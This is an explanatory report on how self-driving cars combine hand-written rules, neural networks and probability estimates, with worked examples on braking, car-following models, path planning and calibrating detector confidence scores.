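# How self-driving cars use machine learning and probability, and how this differs from rule-based control

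## The driving task and the two ways of programming it

In a self-driving car, a computer does some or all of the driver's work. Cameras, radar (which bounces radio waves off objects) and often lidar (which does the same with laser light) measure the surroundings. Software interprets the measurements and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. Engineers can write the software's logic themselves, or they can have a training procedure fit it to recorded examples, which this report calls machine learning.

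The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. The task excludes choosing the destination and the time of the trip, so a car can do the whole driving task and still need someone to tell it where to go.

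### The steps of driving

Engineers commonly split the driving task into four steps. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it. Forecasting estimates where other road users may be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory for the automated car, which engineers call the ego car. A trajectory is a path together with the time at which the car should reach each point on it. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes.

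In the classical design, each step passes on a short list that a person could read. Perception turns millions of pixels and laser points into a box, a label such as "cyclist", a position and a speed for each object. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that engineers value this arrangement because they can debug or replace one part without touching the rest. But errors add up along the chain and information gets lost on the way, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. If perception drops an object from its list, the planning step cannot recover it.

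Perception also includes working out where the car itself is, and satellite positioning alone is too imprecise for that. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes a car that Stanford University entered in a 2007 race for robot cars through a mock town. In one test run, the car's positioning system was off by about 80 cm, which would have put the wheels on the centre line if the software had not corrected the error by matching lane markings and kerbs to a map.

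The division into steps is partly a convention. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, lists only perception, planning and control in his review *Toward Robotic Cars*, and counts predictions as part of perception. However the steps are divided, the car repeats them as it moves. In Junior, sensor data affected the wheels or brakes about 0.3 seconds after it arrived.

### A possible pedestrian behind a van

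Suppose the ego car drives down a city street at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. Thirty metres ahead stands something that may be a pedestrian, and a parked van hides half of it. (The numbers are illustrative.)

At constant speed the car reaches that spot in 30 / 14 ≈ 2.1 seconds. To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, a car must slow down at a rate of *v*² / (2*d*). Braking at once means slowing down at 14² / (2 × 30) ≈ 3.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If the car waits one second for more sensor data, it has 16 m left and must slow down at 14² / (2 × 16) ≈ 6.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. With Junior's delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would cover 4.2 m before any decision took effect.

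Perception has to identify the half-hidden object. Forecasting has to predict whether it will stay put or step into the road, and the planner then has to choose between keeping speed, slowing down and stopping. Only control is easy here. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, gives a similar case, an object appearing from behind a parked car, as his example of a situation where milliseconds matter.

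### Rules, neural networks and probabilities

A hand-written rule is an instruction that an engineer wrote and can read. Montemerlo and colleagues describe two such rules for Junior, which carried a spinning lidar on its roof. The simplest way to find obstacles was to look for laser points at nearly the same horizontal position whose heights differed by more than a set threshold. This rule worked for pedestrians, signposts and cars but not for kerbs, because the sensor's errors were so large that a threshold low enough to catch a kerb would also have produced many false alarms. The team could find kerbs reliably with a different rule, which compared the distances that neighbouring laser beams measured.

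Rule-based control includes more than "if this, then that" instructions. Junior's planner simulated several possible trajectories, gave each a penalty score based mainly on travel time, and chose the one with the lowest score. The car overtook a slower car when the time saved outweighed a small penalty for changing lanes, even though nobody had written an instruction to overtake. The planner was still rule-based because engineers chose the formula and every number in it.

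A neural network is also a formula, but a very long one, and training sets most of its numbers. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and sends the outcome to the next layer. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained such a network at the chip company NVIDIA to steer from a camera image. The network had about 250,000 adjustable numbers, and the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving when they wrote the paper. They wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars.

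The network's output was a single number, one divided by the turning radius in metres. Suppose the human driver took a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 m, so the correct output was 1/50 = 0.020, but the network output 0.014. The error is 0.006, and its square is 0.000036. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change that squared error, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many times with other images. Although nobody had programmed in what a road edge looks like, Bojarski and colleagues found that the network's early layers had come to respond to road outlines. They also wrote that they could not cleanly separate the parts of the network that recognise the road from the parts that steer.

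Either kind of program can produce a probability distribution, which lists the possible answers and their probabilities. For the thing behind the van, these might be 60% for a pedestrian, 30% for a signpost and 10% for a false reading, adding up to 100%. For a quantity such as distance, the distribution is a curve instead of a list. If the curve has the usual bell shape, with an estimate of 30 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, there is about a 95% probability that the true distance is between 29 m and 31 m.

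A program that passes on a single answer would send the planner the same message, "pedestrian, 30 m", whether the probability of a pedestrian was 60% or 99%. Engineers sometimes accept this loss of information on purpose. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race in 2005, calculated the probability that a patch of ground held an obstacle and marked the patch "occupied" once that probability passed a threshold, as Thrun explains in *Toward Robotic Cars*. The planner could then work with a map without probabilities.

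### Two distinctions that people often run together

Engineers set the numbers in a rule-based program, while a training procedure sets them in a learned one. Either kind of program can pass on a single answer or a probability distribution.

An ordinary cruise controller is hand-written. It uses a formula with constants that an engineer picked to turn the difference between the set speed and the actual speed into a single throttle command. A Kalman filter is also hand-written, but it tracks uncertainty. It combines a predicted position with a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain, and outputs an estimate with a margin of error. Stanley and Junior both used Kalman filters to estimate their position and speed.

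The NVIDIA steering network is learned and gives one value. Its output of 0.014 doesn't indicate whether its training data included a thousand such bends or none. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) describes the remaining combination, a learned forecaster that gives probabilities. Built at Waymo, it starts from a fixed set of typical paths. A neural network gives each path a probability, adjusts it to the road, and adds a bell-shaped margin of error around every point along it. For a car nearing a junction, the forecast might be a 30% chance of turning left, 50% of going straight on and 20% of turning right, with margins of error that widen further into the future.

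| | Passes on a single answer | Passes on a probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based** | Cruise controller: one throttle command from a formula | Kalman filter: a position with a margin of error |
| **Learned** | Steering network of Bojarski and colleagues: one turning value per image | Forecaster of Chai and colleagues: several paths, each with a probability |

The table classifies parts of a car, and one car may contain parts from several cells. Junior tracked other vehicles with a hand-written probabilistic method. Its route planner could estimate the chance of completing a lane change at a given spot to be as low as 10%, so it changed lanes early. But when merging into traffic, Junior used a simple threshold on the speed and closeness of other vehicles to judge whether the road was busy, and waited if it was.

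A program that outputs probabilities can be deterministic. The MultiPath forecaster computes its distribution in one pass, without drawing random samples, and Chai and colleagues count the randomness of sampling methods as a drawback in a safety-critical system. Developers normally train a network beforehand, test it, and install it with its weights fixed, so it doesn't learn as the car drives. Stanley was an exception. Its lasers reached only about 26 m ahead, so ten times a second the software used the ground that the lasers had just shown to be drivable as training data, then looked for similar colours and textures further off in the camera image.

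### Supervised driver aids and driverless cars

How much a mistake matters depends on whether a person is there to catch it. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2 the system aids a human driver by steering, controlling speed or both, while the driver supervises the whole time. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions but may prompt a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4 the system must also handle its own failures, for instance by pulling over and stopping, but it operates only within a limited area or set of conditions. Level 5 has no such limit. The two most important cases in practice are the supervised driver aid at Level 2 and the driverless car at Level 4.

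The levels describe the role that the designers gave the human, not how well the car drives. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is negligent but is still the driver. Tesla's system shows how confusing this can be. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as able to carry out the entire driving task on most trips while the driver remains responsible. They use the industry's informal label "L2++", which is not an SAE level. Tesla sells the system in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In Europe the company now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" because Germany considered the old name misleading, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Tesla aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones of its robotaxi fleet, according to Lambert (2026) in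 *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Waymo already carries passengers without a driver in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

A supervised car has a driver whose job is to catch the software's mistakes, though it may look identical to a driverless car from the pavement when nothing goes wrong. If the software classifies the shape behind the parked van as a signpost, an attentive driver may still brake within the 2.1 seconds, whereas nobody on board a driverless car has that job.

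The level also doesn't indicate how engineers programmed the car. In 2007, Junior drove on a closed course with nobody inside and made its decisions with hand-written logic that included 13 named driving states, such as waiting at a stop sign or making a U-turn. Tesla's driver-supervised system relies on a neural network.

### From mostly hand-written to mostly learned

The robot cars of the 2000s made their driving decisions mainly with hand-written code, but learning was already in use. A small neural network called ALVINN produced steering commands in 1988, according to Chen and colleagues, and *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) credits machine learning and probabilistic reasoning for much of that car's software. Learning then spread from perception towards the driving decision itself. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, at first used many specialised models,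 such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green, and gradually merged them into fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour such end-to-end models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes learned parts that predict other road users' behaviour and generate the car's own trajectory, with training signals running through the whole model, but this model keeps a readable list of objects in the middle. A separate layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls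 even this layer "AI-based". These are the companies' own descriptions of software that outsiders cannot inspect, but they agree that by 2026 most of the driving behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code.

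## Controlling a car with hand-written rules

Hand-written driving logic is still in use. Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving vehicles, detects objects with learned models, but version 2.0.0 plans with rules by default, according to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*. Even when a neural network chooses the trajectory, a conventional controller usually makes the car follow it.

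### Feedback control of speed and steering

A feedback controller measures how far the car is from its target, issues a correction, and measures again, many times a second. Paden, Čáp and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles*, attribute the errors that it corrects partly to the planner's simplified model of the car. The most widely used method in robotics is PID control, according to *A Survey of FPGA-Based Robotic Computing* (2020). It adds a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

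correction = *P* × error + *I* × (error added up over time) + *D* × (rate at which the error changes)

Engineers choose the constants *P*, *I* and *D*. Suppose the car should drive at 20 m/s but is driving at 18 m/s, and *P* is 0.5. The proportional term gives an acceleration of 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s². The car then reaches a 5% climb, where gravity slows it by about 0.5 m/s². The proportional term can only balance this if an error of 1 m/s remains, so on its own it would leave the car climbing at 19 m/s. The integral term grows as long as there is an error. Eventually it supplies the whole 0.5 m/s², and the car is back at 20 m/s.

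The derivative term matters most in lane keeping. Suppose the car is 0.4 m left of the lane centre and the proportional term turns the front wheels 2° to the right per metre of error, or 0.8° in total. With this term alone, the car would still be pointing right when it reached the centre, so it would weave from side to side. If the car is already moving back at 0.3 m/s, a derivative term of 3° per m/s adds 0.9° to the left. The wheels then point 0.1° to the left, and the car begins to straighten before it reaches the centre.

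A PID controller follows any target it receives, even one that leads into a parked car. Avoiding other road users takes further rules.

### Emergency braking by time to collision

Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, it is 8 seconds. Under a simple emergency rule, the car brakes fully when the time to collision drops below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

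A fixed threshold suits some speeds better than others. At 14 m/s, a stationary object 1.5 seconds away is 21 m away, and stopping in time takes 14² / (2 × 21) ≈ 4.7 m/s². At 28 m/s, the distance is 42 m and stopping takes 9.3 m/s², which is near the limit on dry asphalt and beyond it on a wet road. A safer rule compares the required braking with the braking the car can deliver. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing make a similar comparison in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. They regard a situation as under control if the required braking is no more than a comfortable value, and as an emergency otherwise.

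Time to collision also does not detect tailgating. If a car follows 5 m behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the rule is not triggered.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing wrote the Intelligent Driver Model to simulate traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed, and engineers now also use it to plan for automated cars. It consists of two formulas:

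acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ − (*G* / *s*)²]

*G* = *s*₀ + *v* × *T* + *v* × Δ*v* / (2 × √(*a* × *b*))

*G* is the desired gap, and the other symbols have these meanings and, for this example, these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | own speed | 20 m/s |
| *v*₀ | desired speed | 30 m/s |
| Δ*v* | closing speed (the car ahead drives at 15 m/s) | 5 m/s |
| *s* | actual gap | 40 m |
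| *s*₀ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| *T* | time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| *a* | maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² |
| *b* | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | exponent | 4 |

The desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 + 20 × 5 / (2 × √1.5) = 2 + 30 + 40.8 = 72.8 m. The acceleration is then 1.0 × [1 − (20/30)⁴ − (72.8/40)²] = 1 − 0.20 − 3.31 ≈ −2.5 m/s², so the car brakes.

The term 1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ covers an empty road, giving full acceleration at a standstill and none at the desired speed. The exponent δ sets how the acceleration falls between those speeds. With δ = 1 it would fall in a straight line, and with a very large δ it would stay constant almost up to the desired speed, as *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) explains. The term with *G* covers the car ahead, and in this example the closing speed affects it most.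 If the car ahead were also driving at 20 m/s, the desired gap would be only 32 m and the ego car would accelerate slightly, at 0.16 m/s².

The result, −2.5 m/s², is harder braking than the "comfortable" 1.5 m/s² because *b* is not a hard limit. According to *Memory effects in microscopic traffic models and wide scattering in flow-density data*, the model keeps braking within *b* in nearly all situations, but here the car starts much too close for how fast the gap is shrinking. After one second of braking this hard, the car would be going 17.5 m/s with a gap of about 36 m, and the formula would give only −0.7 m/s².

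The car's behaviour depends heavily on the constants. *Beyond corridor averages* (2026), which simulates motorway traffic lane by lane, uses a minimum gap of 5 m, a time gap of 3 s, a maximum acceleration of 4 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². With those values, the example above gives an acceleration of −13.9 m/s², which is harder braking than an ordinary car can achieve. The constants may suit a traffic simulation, but an engineer would need to check them before using them in a car.

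### State machines for manoeuvres

The Intelligent Driver Model only covers following a lane. For stop signs, junctions and lane changes, engineers often add a state machine, which is a list of driving states with rules for switching between them. At a stop sign, the car might go from "follow lane" to "stop at line", then "wait" until its turn, and then "cross". Each state sets the goal for the rest of the software. Paden and colleagues consider this natural because driving manuals also prescribe an action for each situation, and programmers can list the situations and actions. Most teams in Junior's 2007 race used state machines.

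*Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017) describes a small state machine. The test car starts in the NOT_READY state, where it has no destination, and drives in the GO state, when nothing requires a stop. An error that no other rule handles switches it to ERROR and ends automated driving. Parts of the state machine ran in parallel, so it could have switched to GO before the route had reached the driving software. The engineers added a handshake so that the machine changes state only after the new state has confirmed that it is ready.

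Junior's state machine also had rules for getting unstuck. If something blocked its lane, the car checked whether it could cross into the opposite lane, and if that was blocked too, it made a U-turn. If it still made no progress for a long time, it planned a path to a nearby point on its route without obeying traffic rules.

### Finding a path

A state such as "follow lane" doesn't specify a trajectory, and finding the best one exactly takes too long. Paden and colleagues explain that nobody knows an efficient exact method even for finding the shortest path of a car-like vehicle among fixed obstacles, so planners use approximations. Textbook planners commonly use a path source to determine where to drive and a trajectory method to determine how fast to drive along the path and how far to deviate from it. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) combined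 four path sources with four trajectory methods, and several of the sixteen planners outscored a learned one in simulation.

The simplest way to get a path is to use a reference line, usually the centre of the lane. This line doesn't account for obstacles, so it may run straight through a parked car, which the trajectory method then has to avoid.

A* (pronounced "A star") searches a grid for a way around. In Look's version, the cells are half a metre wide, and the program blocks those that lie off the road or too close to a stationary object. Each remaining cell's score is the length of the shortest path found to it so far plus its straight-line distance to the goal. For example, a cell scores 30 if the path to it is 12 m long and the goal is 18 m away. The search always continues from the cell with the lowest score. Because the straight-line distance is never longer than the remaining path,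 A* is certain to find the shortest path on the grid. But that path can have corners too sharp for a car to follow.

Hybrid A* builds a path from short arcs that the car can steer, tracking the car's heading as well as its position. Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues developed it for Junior's parking manoeuvres and U-turns, and describe it in *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving*. Every path it finds is drivable, but it may miss the best one because it keeps only one exact position and heading per grid cell. Its speed depends on how well it estimates the remaining distance. In one test, the search examined 21,515 positions with a straight-line estimate but only 1,465 with an estimate that included the car's turning circle. The raw paths contained unnatural swerves, so a second step smoothed them. The whole cycle took 50 to 300 milliseconds.

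RRT* grows a tree of short path segments from the car towards randomly chosen points, and reconnects branches whenever it finds a shorter route. Given unlimited time, it converges on the best path for the simplified vehicle models that the proofs cover. A car has only a fraction of a second to plan, and the proofs don't guarantee how good the path will be by then.

### Turning the path into a trajectory

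A Frenet lattice planner measures position along the road and sideways from its centre line, so it can treat a curve like a straight road. The planner in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Ziegler and colleagues, 2010) generates many smooth candidate trajectories with different end positions and durations. It discards those that would cause a collision or exceed the car's limits, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest penalty. The penalty for a sideways movement includes its duration and its jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes.

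Suppose the car is 1 m left of the centre line and moving parallel to it. For the smoothest return in *t* seconds, the squared jerk adds up to 720 / *t*⁵. If jerk and time have equal weight, the candidates cost:

| Return to the centre in | Jerk | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 22.5 | 2 | 24.5 |
| 3 s | 3.0 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 4 s | 0.7 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 5 s | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 |

The planner takes the 4-second return. If that one would hit a cyclist, it takes the 5-second return instead.

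An optimization planner starts with one rough trajectory and improves it in small steps until no small change lowers the cost. It isn't limited to a fixed set of candidates, but if the first guess passes an obstacle on the right, small changes will never move it to the left, even if the left is better. Look's version therefore starts from several guesses, including one that simply brakes.

A distance-time search keeps the path fixed and chooses only the speed. It uses a grid with distance along the path on one axis and time on the other, and blocks the cells where another road user will be in the way. Suppose the car drives at 14 m/s and a cyclist will cross its path 50 m ahead, between 3 and 5 seconds from now. At constant speed, the car would reach the crossing point after 3.6 seconds, while it is blocked. The car can pass behind the cyclist by slowing down at about 1.6 m/s². To pass in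 front, it would have to accelerate at about 1.8 m/s² and would reach about 70 km/h, which a speed limit of 50 km/h would rule out.

### What speaks for rules

An engineer can trace a rule-based decision to a line of code. In the example above, the calculation shows that the car braked at 2.5 m/s² because the closing speed added 40.8 m to the desired gap. The Intelligent Driver Model has six constants, each with a plain meaning. The steering network of Bojarski and colleagues had about 250,000 parameters, and nobody could trace its output in this way.

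Engineers can also prove that a rule prevents certain collisions. Suppose the software takes 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s². A car at speed *v* then needs 0.3 × *v* + *v*² / 12 metres to stop. If the software always keeps this distance shorter than the clear road ahead, the car cannot hit a stationary object where the clear road ends. With 30 m of clear road, the car can travel at up to about 17 m/s. Paden and colleagues describe emergency-braking systems that apply the same idea to moving traffic by calculating which situations are free of collisions even in the worst case.

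Rules need no training data, so engineers can write one for railway crossings without any recordings of them. In practice, they still use recordings to tune the constants. For one benchmark, Look set the cost weights and safety margins by trying random values on 120 recorded scenes, far less data than a neural network usually needs. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025) add in *SAH-Drive* that rule-based planners run efficiently and handle the situations within their scope well, and that these situations make up most of driving.

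### How rules fail

A threshold can make the car switch rapidly between two actions. Suppose a rule brakes whenever the gap is below 20 m, and the distance measurement is off by up to half a metre. At a true gap of 20 m, the readings jump between 19.6 and 20.4 m, and the car brakes and releases several times a second. The usual fix is to use two thresholds, such as braking below 20 m and releasing only above 23 m, but then the car sometimes brakes for longer than necessary. Planners can have a similar problem. Werling and colleagues showed that the car may overshoot its lane if each new plan differs slightly from the rest of the old one. They avoided this by keeping the old plan among the new candidates.

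A threshold that works in one situation can also fail in another. Junior had been too timid in the qualifying round, so its team reduced the gap it required for merging. In the race, the car then turned left uncomfortably close in front of a robot car moving at about 9 m/s. The team concluded that the new thresholds were too low for faster traffic.

Rules can also conflict. Wooden, Powers and Balch (2007), in *A Modular, Hybrid System Architecture for Autonomous, Urban Driving*, observe that a car in a city has to switch between tasks that sometimes contradict each other. For example, keeping a set speed can conflict with keeping a distance from the car ahead. Werling and colleagues handle this by planning for each goal separately and choosing the trajectory that begins most gently. Penalty scores settle conflicts through their weights, but the choice of weights can have surprising effects.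 In a motorway simulation by the same team, the car always stayed behind slower traffic when sideways and lengthwise movement had about equal weight. When the team made the penalty for sideways movement much lower, the car overtook but also drove recklessly.

The hardest failures to prevent are those in situations that no rule covers. Junior had no rule for traffic lights, and its team had not tested it with pedestrians or cyclists. It did well in a race with a limited set of situations, but *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey, names uncertainty and complex city traffic as the main weakness of state machines. PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner that extends the Intelligent Driver Model, cannot change lanes, according to Fan and colleagues, so it can get stuck behind an obstacle that a human would drive around. Engineers can add the missing rule, but they have to check it against all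 the old ones. Autoware lists such upgrades among the drawbacks of its own rule-based software, along with merging and giving way, where drivers negotiate with each other.

A guarantee holds only if the inputs are right. Treiber and colleagues call the Intelligent Driver Model collision-free, but in their simulations every car was given the exact distance to the car ahead and that car's exact speed. If perception misses the slower car in the worked example, the term with *G* disappears and the formula gives +0.8 m/s² instead of −2.5 m/s². The ego car accelerates and hits the other car in a little under six seconds, although the code contains no error. Wrong forecasts can cause similar problems. Look's best planner checked every trajectory against the forecasts, but it did no better than the learned planner when other cars steered at the ego car, because the forecasts did not include the turn.

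### The pedestrian behind the van

In the scene from the previous section, the ego car drives at 14 m/s and a pedestrian stands 30 m ahead, half hidden by a parked van. Suppose perception has identified her correctly and the planner follows the rule "if there is an object in the lane, brake hard enough to stop before it." She stands beside the lane, so the condition is false and the car keeps its speed. The car also satisfies the stopping-distance rule, since it needs about 20.5 m to stop and the lane is clear for 30 m.

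After 1.3 seconds, when the car is 12 m away, she steps out. Now the rule applies, but the car covers 4.2 m before the brakes respond. Stopping in the remaining 7.8 m would require braking at 12.6 m/s², which is more than the tyres can deliver. Braking at 8 m/s², the car hits her at about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. If it had slowed at a gentle 2.7 m/s² over the previous 18 m, it would have been moving at 10 m/s when she stepped out, and braking at 5.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

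An engineer could widen the rule's braking zone to include the edge of the pavement, but then the car would also brake for people waiting at a bus stop. Whether the car should slow down depends on how likely a pedestrian is to step out, and a yes-or-no test of her position doesn't estimate that.

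## Detecting road users and judging how sure the detector is

The braking rules in the last section apply to an object that perception has already identified. In the scene with the van, the software must first detect the pedestrian from part of an image and a few laser points. Modern detectors learn to do this from labelled examples and attach a score to each detection. Whether the car should act on a score of 0.60 depends on how often detections with that score are correct.

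### What each sensor adds

A camera image shows colour, lettering and fine detail, which help to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, but it doesn't measure distance. Lidar measures distance and shape directly, but its laser points are more widely spaced at long range, so a small or distant object may return only a few. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, and it works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view, as Waymo points out.

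Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, compared combinations of camera, radar and lidar on K-Radar, a set of 58 recorded drives in weather from clear to heavy snow. They measured average precision for detecting cars. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false ones. Adding lidar to one camera-and-radar detector raised the score from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to a lidar-and-radar detector raised it from 77.0 to 80.2 when the camera's view was clear, but lowered it from 59.0 to 55.6 when snow, rain or fog blocked the whole image. The team then trained an extra part of the network to mark unreliable areas of the image, and the score in the blocked cases returned to 59.0.

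### From sensor data to boxes

Detectors learn from recordings in which every object has a labelled box. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes one widely used set, nuScenes. It contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. Its boxes cover ten classes of object.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) studied a common detector design in a camera version and a lidar version. The network's early layers turn the pixels or laser points into features, which are lists of numbers that describe local patterns. It also has 900 "object queries". Each query is a list of 256 numbers that represents one possible object, and over six layers it gathers the features relevant to that object. Small networks at the end then turn each query into a box, with a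 position, size, heading and speed, and into one score per class. Most queries match no real object and should get low scores. In the tests, a box counts as correct if its class is right and its centre lies within 2 m of the real object's centre.

### Scores that add up to one

Before the scores, the network produces a raw number called a logit for each class. The softmax function turns logits into scores:

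score of a class = e^(its logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

Suppose the logits for the thing behind the van are 1.79 for "pedestrian", 1.10 for "signpost" and 0 for "false reading". Raising e to these powers gives about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Many detectors, including the two that Beemelmanns and colleagues studied, instead apply the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) to each class separately. Those scores also lie between 0 and 1 but needn't add up to 1.

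Softmax scores look like probabilities because the formula turns any three numbers into positive scores that add up to one. A detector with no class for horse-drawn carriages would, given one, still divide the full 100% among its existing classes.

Training also tends to make the scores too high. The usual penalty for a training example is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, which is 0.105 for a score of 0.90 and 0.010 for a score of 0.99. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by pushing the scores up. The paper compares an old five-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one. The newer one was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy, while the old one's average score nearly matched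 its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers check this on validation recordings, which they keep out of training. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes with the label "pedestrian" on such recordings:

| Score range | Average score | Boxes | Real pedestrians | Observed frequency | Gap |
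|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.35 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.90 | 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the boxes: 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. The box behind the van has a score of 0.60, which puts it in the third row. Only 60 of the 150 boxes in that row contained a pedestrian, so the planner should use a probability of 0.40.

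A detector's average calibration error can be small even when its scores for individual classes are far off. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses microphones to listen for pedestrians. Its overall calibration error was only 0.07 to 0.08, yet only about 18% of its "pedestrian" predictions were right. Its scores were too high for "pedestrian" and too low for "no pedestrian", and these errors cancelled out when the calculation grouped both kinds of prediction together.

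Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful, either. In the table, 320 of the 1,000 boxes contain a pedestrian. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.32 would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't help distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost. The table also leaves out pedestrians the detector didn't draw a box around.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number *T* before the softmax. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits held-out data. A *T* above 1 pulls the scores closer together. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

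With *T* = 2, the logits for the box behind the van become 0.90, 0.55 and 0, and the scores become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Lowering the pedestrian score to 0.40 takes a *T* of about 4.2. But for a pedestrian in plain view with scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, that temperature would lower the 0.90 to 0.50. Since 80% of such boxes are correct, no single temperature fits both rows of the table.

Platt scaling multiplies a logit by an adjustable number *a*, adds a second adjustable number *b* and applies the sigmoid function. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.81, the four average scores in the table become 0.05, 0.19, 0.40 and 0.80, which almost exactly match the observed frequencies. Isotonic regression is more flexible still. It fits a step function that converts raw scores to observed frequencies and never gives a higher score a lower probability. For the ten classes of nuScenes, Beemelmanns and colleagues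 needed 10 numbers for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 1,364 for isotonic regression.

### Choosing a detection threshold

Many planners take a list of objects without probabilities, so boxes below some probability threshold have to be left off the list. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves out more real pedestrians. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) sets the threshold using λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability *p* of being real, keeping it adds 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it adds *p* misses, which are as bad as λ × *p* false alarms. Keeping it is the better choice when *p* is at least 1 / (1 + λ).

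If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is a probability of 0.10. In the table above, this means keeping every box with a raw score of 0.25 or more:

| Lowest raw score kept | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | Cost (9 × misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 680 | 680 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 300 | 480 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 140 | 680 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 50 | 1,130 |

Suppose the 1,000 boxes came from 100 hours of driving and the car braked for every false alarm. With a threshold of 0.25, it would brake needlessly three times an hour. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would reduce that to once every two hours, but the detector would miss six times as many pedestrians. Real cars compare several images before they brake, which removes many false alarms.

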